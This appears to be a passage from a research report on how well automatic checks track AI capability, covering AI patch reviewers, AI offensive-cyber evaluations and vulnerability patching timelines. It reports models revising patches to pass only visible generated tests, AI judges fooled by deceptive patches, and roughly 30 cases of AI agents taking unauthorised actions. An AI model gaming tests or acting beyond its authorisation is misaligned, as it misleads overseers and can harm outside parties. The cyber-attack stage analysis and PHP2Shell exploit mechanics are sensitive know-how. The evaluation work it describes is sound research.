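| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 | $0.01 |

The best reviewer, Opus at high effort, still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Suppose one incoming patch in six is wrong, which is about the rate SWE-ABS gives for Django. Out of 1,000 patches, Opus would reject about 91 of the 167 wrong ones, but also about 48 good ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. That is a useful gain for $120, but nearly one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

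Having the same model review a patch again probably wouldn't catch many more of the wrong ones. If five reviewers each independently missed 45% of the wrong patches, only about 2% would get past all five (0.45^5). But when Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews, it gave the same verdict every time.

The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. An AI that classified the results judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. It was confident that the report did require it for only six. All three models did best on those six, but that is too few to give a reliable rate. Opus may also have remembered some of the official fixes, which complicates the result. Given only the problem reports and no code, it could write out 67% of the lines in the official fixes that the reports didn't already contain.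 Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses an AI reviewer in this way, although the results don't make that approach look good.

The study does not reliably show whether the patches were secure. The reviewers had instructions to mention security concerns but not to reject a patch because of them, so a working patch that introduced a vulnerability could pass both the tests and the review. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI judge tried to spot security patches designed to deceive it. Its accuracy averaged 55.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the patches were bad.

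Developers can also have an AI write more tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used AI-generated tests to choose among proposed fixes. Of the fixes that passed, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the tests also rejected 80% of all the correct fixes. Generated tests are also weaker when the same model writes the code, because a misreading of the problem can end up in both.

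### Training on a check and relying on it

Premise R1 of the reply from software requires only that the checks be good enough to train on. A simple model shows how weak that requirement is. Let q be the share of a system's attempts that are correct, a the chance that the check passes a correct attempt, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. The average score is

aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q.

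This rises with q whenever a is greater than b. So a system that gets better at the task gets a higher score, even from a poor check. Opus at high effort passed 94% of correct patches and 45% of wrong ones, and a developer could train on that signal. Someone who relies on the check needs to know how many of the accepted attempts are correct, which is

aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

With the same reviewer, an accepted patch has a 91% chance of being correct if five attempts in six are correct, but only a 67% chance if half are. If a release combines 20 patches, each with an independent 91% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 16%. Many of the errors would be minor and affect only unusual inputs, but the developers would not know which ones were minor.

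The model's main weakness is that it treats b as fixed. A system can also raise its score by getting better at writing wrong code that passes. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o revised their patches using feedback from AI-generated tests, while the researchers kept the benchmark's own tests hidden. After the revisions, 22 more of Claude's patches passed the generated tests, but only 8 more passed the hidden ones as well. For GPT-4o the figures were 22 and 9. Most of the apparent improvement was code that satisfied only the tests the models could use. The experiment covered revisions by two old models rather than training, but training rewards the same behaviour over far more attempts.

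There is some evidence that this has not cancelled out the real progress. In METR's study, maintainers accepted a larger share of the code from newer models than from older ones. The acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, though METR considers that difference uncertain. The maintainers' judgment was not part of the benchmark's score, so the models had improved at more than passing its tests.

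R1 therefore holds for programming as a claim about training, but a developer who wants to rely on the result needs checks the system has not learned to pass. At present, a person often has to read the code, which is slow. Such checks are less necessary when a failed attempt has minor consequences and a success is easy to recognise.

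## Which parts of a cyber operation can be checked automatically

An attacker can use code that usually fails, as long as it works once and the failures have few consequences. This makes parts of hacking better suited to automatic checking than ordinary programming is. The advantage shrinks when the attacker moves from a private copy of the software to a system that other people own and monitor.

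### The stages of an operation

A *cyber operation* is a series of steps for getting into a computer system without permission and using it. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an operation into seven stages, from scouting the target to controlling its network. The table below uses six stages, to separate the work an attacker can do in private from the work on the target. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not allow, and an *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability.

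| Stage | What a machine can check | How soon | What a failed attempt costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerability | Whether an input makes the program crash or break a stated rule | Seconds | Computing time |
| Building an exploit | Whether it retrieves a secret placed on a test machine | Seconds or minutes | Computing time |
| Gaining entry | Whether a command runs on the target | Seconds through a software flaw, perhaps days if it depends on an employee's mistake | The owner may notice and close the route |
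| Moving through the network | Whether the attacker controls another account or machine | Minutes or hours | An alarm, and perhaps the loss of all access so far |
| Staying unnoticed | Whether a particular automatic alarm went off | At once in a test, weeks or months on a real network | Usually the end of the operation |
| Causing an effect | Whether a file left the network or a machine stopped | At once for the technical effect, months for how people respond | Often the only chance |

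A crash is a quick but rough signal, because many crashes are harmless. A returned secret is a much stronger signal. The tester puts a long random string where only a successful intruder can read it, and a program compares the AI's answer with the original. If the string has 128 random bits, a guess has a one in 2^128 chance (about one in 3 × 10^38) of being right. Unlike the tests for AI-written patches, this check almost never passes a wrong attempt, so a developer can both train on it and rely on it. But it shows only that the secret got out, not how it got out.

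Attackers can also practise the first two stages offline. Anyone can install a widely used program on their own machine and attack it as often as they like without alerting its maker. A particular company's network is much harder to copy, since outsiders rarely know its settings, passwords or staff habits.

Repeated attempts also help less against live targets. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt is almost sure to succeed eventually if it can keep trying. But suppose each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the owner, who then shuts the system out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 51%, even with no limit on the number of attempts.

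Intruders get the poorest feedback on whether they have stayed unnoticed. Defenders who have spotted an intruder sometimes watch for a while before they act, so a quiet week doesn't show that nobody has noticed. When they do act, the intruder may never learn which step revealed the operation. A test network can record whether its automatic alarms went off, but this shows only whether the intruder avoided those particular alarms.

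A little evidence suggests that AI has improved less at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. Verifier's law would predict this if evasion gives a worse training signal. However, the comparison covers only two models from one company, and OpenAI may not have trained them to avoid detection.

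### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a *capture-the-flag task*, an AI must exploit a weakness in a system and return a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a large collection of these tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

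AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of an expert's time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months (growing about 2.8-fold a year), and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months (about 5.9-fold a year). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since beaten both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not yet tell whether these results marked the start of a faster trend.

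Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate's weak point is that few of the tasks are long. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Also, for more than half of the tasks, the length is an expert's estimate rather than a measured time.

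These tasks cover only fragments of an operation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that the institute built larger tests because these tasks were unrealistic and too simple and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

### Cyber ranges

A *cyber range* is a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities that an AI must attack through a long chain of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

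In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the later version of Mythos Preview was better on this range, because two versions with the same 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. By August GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

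AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck among the ordinary office computers and didn't finish, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial ones. The newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Even a completed run doesn't show how a real plant's engineers and safety equipment would respond.

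AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. One likely reason is that a mistake in these ranges wastes only computing time.

Both ranges began with the attacker already having access to the network. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alerts. The ranges therefore tested movement through a network but left out most of the difficulty of getting in and staying unnoticed.

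A harder range, Zero Energy, restored some of that difficulty. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong login controls and automatic protection on its machines. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

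AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

In AISI's hardened cyber range, models had to return a secret belonging to an administrator's account, and AISI gave them no hints. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A clear final score was enough to measure success even though nobody had written down the intermediate steps.

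Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22%. All twelve runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others. A mistake in the range's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. AISI had meant them to break in from outside first. A model that returned the secret got the same score whether or not it had done so.

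Help Net Security lists several other ways in which the test was easier than many real attacks:

- No person or AI was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because it worked badly with the simulation.
- The software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- AISI ran the models without the safeguards that restrict their public versions.

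AISI calls its findings a floor, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. That is reasonable for the models' skill at this kind of problem, but the findings don't set a minimum success rate against a company whose staff respond to alarms, because the range had no such staff.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's grading scheme for dangerous capabilities is called the Preparedness Framework. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity:

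- Without human help, it finds *zero-days*, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker, across well-protected ("hardened") systems and builds working exploits for them.
- Given only a general objective, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

The rating describes what a model can do with suitable tools and access, so OpenAI can give the rating to a model whose public version refuses to do those things.

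OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included information about those vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a second test, built from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

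During that test Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. The score depended on whether the code ran, not on whether it matched a stored answer. With this kind of check, a method can pass even if the test's designers didn't know about it.

The finding closest to the definition came from assessments led by human experts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the model, without its production safeguards, could use unknown vulnerabilities to run code of its choice in hardened browsers, and could also create exploits that gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems.

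Irregular's assessment was more limited. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the evaluators may have used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed threshold. The Zero Energy results later gave OpenAI's rating some outside support, and AISI considers them consistent with it, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. As Socket describes them, neither route to the rating requires a model to stay unnoticed or keep its access once the owner responds.

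### Whether the skill carries over to real networks

*When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article from June 2026, warns that simulated tests give a limited understanding of how models perform in real use. AISI got some direct evidence by having several models attack a test copy of its own cloud systems, which had the same defences and detection systems as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing. AISI compares the skills involved, such as combining several techniques into one attack, to those it measures on its cyber ranges. Skill at finding weaknesses therefore carried over to at least one real organisation's software, though AISI was testing its own systems.

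TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, and that about half of these cases reached an outside party.

Gaining entry is harder to simulate. Among large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Attackers exploited public-facing applications, exploited remote access services, misused valid accounts or sent *phishing* messages, which trick people into giving something away. Vulnerabilities in common software can be reproduced on a test machine, but a particular employee's response to a particular message cannot, and the employee may report a failed attempt.

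Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. He notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks. He also says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. An attacker who can choose among thousands of organisations can avoid the best-defended ones, but one who wants something from a particular organisation has to deal with its defences.

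Attacks already under way fit the first case better. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of the vulnerabilities involved were new, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Haigh expects defenders could detect attacks like those on Zero Energy, but he warns, according to Diario TI, that detection helps only if they react in time. If an attack were as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, a security team that reviews its alerts once a day might not see it until it was over.

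## Whether discovered vulnerabilities give lasting access or get patched

A vulnerability is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it. AI helps both the attackers who look for flaws and the people who fix them, so faster discovery could give attackers more lasting access or less. The outcome depends on three lengths of time. Suppose an intruder finds a flaw in the program a town's water utility uses to control its pumps.

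- The *secret* lasts until someone else finds the flaw and the program's maker releases a fix, called a patch.
- The utility's *unpatched copy* lasts until its engineers install the patch. In the meantime the flaw is an *n-day*, a public flaw with a fix that some users have not installed.
- The intruder's *foothold* is anything they leave on the utility's server for later use, such as a hidden account. It lasts until someone finds and removes it, and installing the patch doesn't do that.

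If the flaw stays secret for five months, the engineers take another two months to install the patch, and the hidden account survives for a year after that, the intruder can have access for 19 months, including 12 after the server was patched.

### A model of rediscovery

Suppose other people find each secret flaw and get it fixed at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that a flaw is still usable after t years is e^(−λt), and about half of a large set of flaws will be fixed after (ln 2)/λ years, the half-life. The half-life is 11.6 years if λ is 0.06, which means about 6% of the remaining flaws are fixed each year, and about four months if λ is 2.

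An attacker who keeps searching can replace the flaws they lose. If they find d new flaws a year and hold a stock of S, the stock grows by d − λS a year, so it settles at S = d/λ.

| New flaws a year (d) | Rate of loss (λ) | Half-life of each flaw | Eventual stock (d/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 11.6 years | 167 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 months | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 months | 50 |

At the slow rate of loss, the stock would take about 38 years to get within 10% of 167. At the fast rate, it would take just over a year to get within 10% of 5 or 50.

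If AI speeds up the attacker and everyone else by the same factor, the attacker's average stock of flaws, d/λ, doesn't change, but each flaw lasts for less time. Even an average stock of five gives almost continuous access. If discoveries and losses happen at random, the chance of holding no flaws at a given moment is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. The attacker can therefore keep access for years by replacing short-lived flaws with new ones.

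The model leaves out two difficulties that real attackers face. A flaw helps only if the attacker can build a working exploit for it and the target runs the affected software, so someone targeting one utility may hold 50 flaws and be unable to use any of them. Using each new flaw also means another attempt to gain entry, which could set off an alarm. On the other hand, a second intruder who finds the same flaw and keeps quiet doesn't get it patched, so only discoveries that lead to a fix count towards λ.

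If makers release 100 patches a year for a utility's software, and its engineers take 30 days to install each one, about eight known flaws are unpatched at any time (100 × 30/365). An attacker who can quickly turn a patch into an exploit doesn't need undisclosed flaws to get into such a utility.

### Rediscovery before AI

The best-known estimate of how long undisclosed vulnerabilities last comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation published in 2017. They obtained a private group's records of about 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. Over a year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5. A constant loss of 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, so a model with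 a single constant rate is only a rough guide.

In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rate from more than 4,300 flaws in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. By their estimate, at least two parties independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, which would give a half-life of about three to four years. The results probably differ partly because RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep, while the flaws in the other study had been reported to software makers and were probably easier to find. Neither set is a random sample of all flaws, and nobody can draw one, because it would have to include undiscovered flaws.

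Researchers also disagreed about whether flaws are sparse or dense, which the security researcher Dan Geer asked in a 2014 talk. Suppose a program has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and other people find and fix m of them a year. Then λ is m/N. If they fix 600 a year, λ is 0.06 for a program with 10,000 flaws but 2 for a program with 300. Geer proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for flaws and publish them. This would work only if flaws were sparse, because if they were dense, fixing 600 would barely reduce an attacker's chance of finding another.

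In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found some evidence that the supply of flaws shrinks. People reported fewer flaws over time in the oldest code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But the process was slow, and the median flaw in that code lasted at least 2.6 years.

### Anthropic's findings and the fixes

AI has increased the number of software flaws people find much faster than the number they fix. In April 2026 Anthropic started a project to let makers of important software search their code for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had similar models. By 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

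Organisations that could fix their own code did so quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, and business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an Anthropic tool that uses a weaker model. Open-source projects, usually maintained by volunteers, have been slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

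| Findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Over these 164 days, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and released 532 more patches. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released patches at a yearly rate of about 0.4 times the average backlog, which corresponds to a half-life of about 1.7 years for an unpatched flaw.

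That estimate is probably too long, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may not describe real flaws. In May, Anthropic estimated that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws that take longer to fix.

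Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about the flaw. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic also says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they confirm. About 28,000 more candidates had been sent to neither reviewers nor maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

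These totals are hard for outsiders to check. In June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained of "something fishy" in the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its more detailed public ledger. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Claude also appeared to overstate severity. Among flaws with ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

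Garrity also found some evidence of rediscovery. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 patched flaws in the ledger, they make up about 9% of that group. Some of those patches may have removed a flaw by accident, without anyone rediscovering it. But Garrity expects such overlaps to become more common as unreported findings get older.

### Known attacks have grown more slowly than disclosures

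Public records show the same surge in discoveries. New entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, passed 70,000 by the end of September 2026, up 105% from a year earlier. Additions to KEV, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, rose by only 37%. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, Rosendahl (2026) points out that KEV had also grown by 30% the year before.

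The share of flaws with known attacks therefore fell by about a third (1.37/2.05 ≈ 0.67), even though their number rose by more than a third. The share can fall simply because AI has added many flaws that no attacker wants. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers are known to have exploited only three of the 975 (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*).

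Rosendahl's figures also suggest that attackers still rely heavily on unpatched copies of software. About a third of the KEV entries were for flaws from 2025 or earlier. Of the KEV entries for flaws published in 2026, CISA added 29% on the day the flaw became public, which suggests that attackers were using those flaws by then. The share for 2025 was 27%, so there was little sign of a shift towards secret flaws.

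Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

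All these counts can miss secret use. CISA adds a flaw to KEV only if it has a CVE number and there is reliable evidence of an attack, so KEV leaves out flaws that only the attacker knows about. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count of zero-days covers only the exploitation it tracks and may change as past incidents come to light. An attacker who hits thousands of computers is likely to trigger an alarm somewhere, but one who uses a flaw against three carefully chosen networks may never do so. The slow growth of KEV is therefore fairly good evidence about mass attacks by criminals, but much weaker evidence about espionage, where intruders have more reason to stay hidden for a long time.

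### wp2shell

In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in the core of WordPress, a program that runs hundreds of millions of websites. Anyone could use it to run code on a site without logging in. The firm says it was the first WordPress core flaw of this kind in almost a decade, and that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found it in about ten hours for $25 of computing. That price doesn't include the researchers' time and may not include searches that found nothing. But if the true cost was anywhere near $25, many other people could have afforded to find the flaw, so it was unlikely to stay secret for long.

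The researchers reported the flaw, and WordPress released a patch. Working exploits were public within hours, and attackers were using the flaw within two days. A patch helps attackers because they can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, and AI makes that comparison faster.

Most organisations take far longer than two days to install a patch. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that it took about 55 days for organisations to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list once patches were available, and that about 8% remained open after a year. The industry's usual disclosure rules also depend on attackers being slow. Someone who finds a flaw normally gives the maker 90 days to fix it. If a patch arrives sooner, they wait about 45 more days before publishing the details. This wait offers much less protection if attackers can work out the details from the patch in an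 afternoon. Automatic updates help more, and WordPress installs its minor security releases automatically by default.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. They affect versions as far back as 5.4, from 2012. When a PHP program runs out of memory, it stops and jumps to cleanup code. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the cleanup code treats the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who sends a request that runs out of memory at the right moment can fill the unfinished part with their own bytes and may be able to run code on the server.

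PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). They weren't concerned at first, then repeatedly changed their minds about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Only the fix, which came long after the discovery, counts towards λ.

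The security firm Calif found the exploitable flaws in August 2026. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026) reports that the research team at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently. Tom's Hardware credits the discovery to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Daniel Card, a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, and that AI helped. The flaw had gone 14 years without a fix, and two independent discoveries so close together suggest that λ had become high for it.

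The plan was to keep the details private until the patch was ready. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* describes how that plan failed, based on the PHP Foundation's post-mortem and Fastly's web traffic records. The first row of the table comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time (UTC), October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone attempts the exploit on a *honeypot*, a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attacks |
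| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the patch a day earlier than planned |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes copies of PHP that contain the fix |
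| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch |

Amazon doesn't know how the person behind the first attempt learned of the flaws. That person may have rediscovered the flaws or heard about them through an earlier leak. It is also unclear whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said it saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and eventually millions. Not all of this kind of traffic was hostile. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third of them were labelled as defensive checks.

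For several days, nobody could show that an attack had succeeded against a real organisation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked PHP2Shell to an intrusion at a European government agency but withdrew that claim on 25 October, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. An attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP on a server and get past a defence that places data at random locations in memory. Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on his honeypots, but their setup made the exploit easier. Dan Guido, head of the security firm Trail of Bits, said his company had an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary configurations.

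ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA added the PHP flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 26 October and gave US federal agencies three days to install the patches. CISA named no victims. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly warned that confirmed break-ins usually come to light only weeks or months later, when investigations finish.

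The first confirmed victims emerged within days. The security firm Dream reported that a suspected Chinese state group had taken full control of 25 Palo Alto Networks systems on 23 and 24 October. Palo Alto confirmed the findings on 29 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*, the attackers had studied the firewalls' software, adapted the exploit to nine software versions and tested it in a lab. They also used the language models DeepSeek and Kimi. They found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet but concentrated on a few, including three servers in an environment linked to the US government.

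By mid-November, ITPro could report only a handful of confirmed break-ins after millions of attempts. Some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated, which is a reasonable view of the danger to an ordinary website. But the attackers had chosen their targets carefully, so the number of break-ins is a poor measure of the access they gained.

### How long the patches took and what they left behind

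The attackers benefited from the delay before a fix reaches products that include the patched software. PHP released its patch on 21 October, but Palo Alto's firewalls contain PHP, so their owners had to wait for Palo Alto's own update. A day later, Palo Alto had not released any updates, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). Cisco was still checking whether 31 of its products and services were affected. Palo Alto scheduled its last updates for 30 October, nearly a week after the attacks.

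PHP2Shell gave the attackers only limited rights on a firewall, so they then used Fragnesia, an older flaw in the Linux kernel, to gain full control. Researchers had disclosed Fragnesia in May, but Palo Alto fixed it in its firewalls only on 25 November, more than six months later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* adds that the earlier PHP update had blocked the only known way to reach Fragnesia on these devices. An unpatched flaw can therefore be harmless for months and become dangerous when someone finds a way to reach it.

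Ordinary PHP servers will take even longer to patch. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* cites an estimate by the scanning service Censys that more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable on 23 October. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of installations ran versions that the PHP project no longer supports. Some operating-system suppliers write their own fixes for old versions, so a server can be less vulnerable than its version number suggests. But some servers will stay vulnerable because their owners have no fix available or never install it.

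Attackers may keep their access even after all of these patches are installed. Less than 15 minutes after their first request, the attackers had installed a hidden program that gave them continuing control of a firewall. Within hours of taking over a firewall linked to the US government, they had moved into the internal network and begun attacking its Active Directory, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and permissions. Dream's researchers believed the attackers still had access, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Clubic's *Palo Alto corrige une faille Linux exploitée par des pirates* points out that an update does not remove an administrator account that an intruder created, recover stolen passwords or delete a hidden program, so someone has to look for each of these.

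Estimates of how long intruders stay vary widely. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, put the median at 11 days for intrusions it investigated in 2024. That figure includes extortion attacks, in which the criminals announce themselves. In 2025 Mandiant described a suspected Chinese espionage campaign in which intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, hiding on network equipment that often can't run security software. Neither figure includes undetected intrusions.

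### Whether the supply of flaws will run out

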